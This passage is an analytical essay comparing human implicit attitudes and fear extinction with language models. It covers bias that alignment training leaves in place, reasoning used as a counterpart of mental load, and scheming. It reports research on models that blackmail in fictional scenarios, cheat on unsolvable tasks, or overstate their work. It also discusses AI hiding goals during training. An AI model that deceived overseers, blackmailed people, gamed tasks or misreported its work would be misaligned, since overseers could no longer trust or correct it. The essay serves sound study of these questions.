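Social bias is a poor example of an old evaluation simply surviving beneath a new one, though Marin-Llobet and colleagues use it as one. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training, which aims to make a model follow human values. Some prompts asked for associations with the words "black" and "white", and others asked the model to rate such associations directly. Alignment increased the implicit bias because it made the model less likely to represent the ambiguous words as races. If the bias had only survived, it should have stayed about the same. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want developers to release copies of their models from successive training stages, which would let outside researchers check how often training increases a bias in this way.

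It is also unclear how much models' implicit and explicit biases differ. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested models' attitudes to an urban variety of Dutch associated with several ethnic groups. Models with stronger implicit associations also gave more stereotyped ratings, with a correlation of .67 when the implicit task named the groups. This is evidence against two unrelated systems. There could still be a gap, because every model could give kinder ratings than its associations suggest without changing the order of the models.

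### Counterparts of mental load

The fourth premise requires some equivalent of the digits that people hold in mind in load experiments, but no exact equivalent exists. Remembering digits uses up attention that a person needs to retrieve a newer attitude, and a language model has no single reserve of attention that a second task is known to drain in the same way. Researchers could instead cut the model's reasoning short, give it unfamiliar inputs, or set it long and difficult tasks.

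Cutting a model's reasoning short is the closest equivalent to hurrying a person. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can often switch this off. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, switched it off for the word-association task from Bai's group, using fifteen stereotypes. A score of 1 means that every choice fitted the stereotype, and 0 means no bias.

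| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

We would expect the Claude result if the model had an override that needed reasoning to take effect. The Claude comparison used one model with reasoning switched on and off, so it is cleaner than the GPT comparison, which used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. But Gemini, tested the same way as Claude, showed no reliable change, and neither did Llama.

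Apsel and Jones ran a second experiment with words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in meaning but tend to appear near negative or positive words. Reasoning did not weaken the models' associations with these words. Apsel and Jones conclude that the difference between answering with and without reasoning does not closely match that between explicit and implicit thought in people. The result is less of a problem for the idea of an override. Developers train models not to express racial stereotypes, but presumably nobody has trained them to treat "cause" as neutral, so reasoning would have no trained response to retrieve.

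More reasoning can also make bias worse. Wu, Nian and colleagues point out in *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* that intermediate steps containing stereotypes can reinforce those stereotypes and lead to a wrong conclusion. A long chain of reasoning therefore doesn't simply have the opposite effect of mental load.

The amount of reasoning a model does can also serve as a measure. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, told models to sort names either with a stereotype or against it, and counted the tokens of reasoning before each answer. Four of the five models used more tokens when they had to go against the stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for race and gender, probably because its safety training led it to flag the stereotyped instructions. The token count is a counterpart of response time on the IAT and has the same weakness. A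 higher count shows that two things conflict, but not which of them the model learned first, or whether training was ever meant to remove either.

Researchers have tested unfamiliar inputs the most. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe work by Valentin Hofmann's group on models that spoke well of African Americans when asked directly. When the only cue to a person's race was their dialect, the models were more likely to give a low-status job to someone who wrote in African American English, or to convict them of a crime, than someone who wrote the same thing in Standard American English. In several of the experiments on fine-tuned models, changing the format or topic also brought back old behaviour.

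However, an unfamiliar input is more like a change of setting than like cognitive load. A distracted person has learned the newer response to dogs but can't retrieve it in time, whereas a model that misbehaves on an unusual prompt may never have learned to apply the newer response there. The best-tested counterpart should therefore be grouped with renewal, and it gives little support to the specific claim that an override fails when resources are short.

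There is some early evidence from difficult tasks. In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, Jahara, Dredze and Levy built puzzles of varying complexity whose solutions fit a stereotype, contradict it or have nothing to do with it. They report that safety measures suppress overt bias, while subtler bias appears during complex reasoning. This subtler bias may also come from guessing, since a model that loses track of a puzzle could fall back on stereotypes.

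Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) comes closer to putting a model under pressure. It reports patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions, without claiming that the model feels anything. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger when the model repeatedly failed at a programming task or was running out of tokens. When the researchers strengthened it artificially, the model cheated more often on tasks it couldn't solve. An early version of the model blackmailed someone in 22 per cent of runs in a set of fictional scenarios, and did so more often when the researchers strengthened the pattern. Pressure can evidently affect whether a model behaves as its developers intended, but the experiments did not establish that training had once suppressed the blackmail or the cheating, so they can't show that an old disposition came back.

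None of these experiments compared the model with one that had never had the tendency. A better test would start with two models that behave identically, like the bilingual and English-only models in the distillation experiments, and give both a long distracting task. If Korean then appeared only in the formerly bilingual model's answers, that would be evidence for the fourth premise. Researchers could then repeat the test with a more worrying tendency.

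### A leftover reaction and a protected goal

The fifth premise can mean two very different things. One is that a leftover tendency might influence what a model does, as an old dislike might make the woman lean away from a dog. The other is that the model might have a goal that it hides and protects. Many people who talk about scheming fear the second possibility, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own ends later. A scheming model would need to know that it was in training, care about what happened afterwards, and choose its answers accordingly.

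An overridden attitude differs from a concealed one in that the model does nothing to preserve it. A model with a leftover reaction and no plan would still relearn the old attitude quickly, show traces of it to a probe, and lapse into it when prompted in an unusual format. Any one of these findings should therefore raise the probability of a hidden goal only slightly.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* rejects this part of the comparison. It describes models that exaggerate their work or declare a task finished too early, seem abashed when someone points this out, and then do it again. In its experiments, mid-sized models trained on their own plausible but false reasoning ended up almost the same as models trained on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what a model knew had only a weak effect on unrelated dishonesty. The paper suggests that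 general deception may require agency, private information that lasts, and successful concealment over time, none of which is needed for a quick negative reaction to dogs.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that the methods used to study scheming at the time were not rigorous enough to support strong claims in either direction. It compares them with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, which suffered from researchers' bias. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that behaviour trained into a model artificially may be shallower than real scheming, so methods that remove the first might not remove the second. It proposes practising removal on habits that models already have, such as flattering users.

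Anthropic suggests that training a model not to express emotion might leave the emotion representations in place and teach the model to mask them, and that this masking could spread. The experiments did not test this hypothesis, but they did show that a representation can affect behaviour without appearing in the text. With the "desperate" pattern strengthened, the model in some cases cheated while its reasoning read as calm and methodical.

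A leftover reaction can still be dangerous without a plan behind it. If a model retains a readiness to help with crimes, a user can supply the plan. Models also act far more often than people do. Suppose that an old tendency affects one action in 250, and that each action is independent. An agent that takes 1,000 actions would then show it at least once with probability

1 − (249/250)^1000 = 0.98

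Implicit evaluations predict people's behaviour only weakly, and most single reactions have little consequence. The same weak influence would matter more in a system that screens a million job applications.

### Disuse

People forget things they never use, although they may forget the newer learning first. In *ConFER* (2024), a computational model of fear extinction, an extinguished fear returns completely after 21 simulated days, even though the link between the setting and the original shock also decays. Later experiences can interfere with either memory. If the woman avoided dogs for ten years, her old dislike might therefore fade, or she might forget her reasons for giving it up before the dislike fades.

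A trained model has no equivalent of those ten years. Its weights change only when somebody trains it, so a disposition cannot fade or recover while the model sits unused or answers questions. If its behaviour changes from one month to the next while the weights stay the same, the cause must be the input, the surrounding software or chance.

What happens to an unexpressed disposition during training depends on why it is unexpressed. If the training examples would normally bring it out, gradient descent weakens it until it rarely affects the output, and then puts very little further pressure on it. If none of the examples would bring it out, or if developers only filter the model's answers, there may be no pressure on it at all. *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* gives a human analogy for this case, in which a small child loves being high up and would like to climb the biggest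 mountain in the world. It is easy to keep the child off Everest but very hard to stop the child from wanting to go.

Continued training can still wear a disposition away by accident. Luo and colleagues found that the late loss of representations came from random variation between batches of training examples, which keeps jostling the weights after the behaviour has settled. A steady push moves a weight by about the learning rate times the number of steps. Random nudges partly cancel, so they move it by the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. To cover a distance d at learning rate r therefore takes

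d / r steps with a steady push, and (d / r)² steps with random nudges.

If d is 1 and the learning rate r is 0.01, suppression should take 100 steps and the loss of representations 10,000. Halving the learning rate should double the time to suppression to 200 steps and quadruple the time to the loss of representations to 40,000. The models followed this pattern, with the first time growing as 1/r and the second as 1/r². In another test, the researchers stopped penalising the discarded expansions once they had become unlikely enough. The representations decayed just as fast, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

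This loss resembles interference in human memory more than fading, because it happens only while the model is learning something else. Developers can also control it. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, made the loss happen sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. But drift is unlikely to remove a representation that the model still needs. A model has to recognise a request for a bomb recipe to refuse it, so training on refusals may preserve much of the knowledge behind the answer.

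Any trace of an old evaluation left in a model when training stops will not fade, because the weights no longer change. A person's memory can fade over ten years, so if the woman shows no sign of her old dislike in that time, that is some evidence that it has faded. If a model with fixed weights behaved well for ten years, that would be evidence only about the kinds of input it had received.
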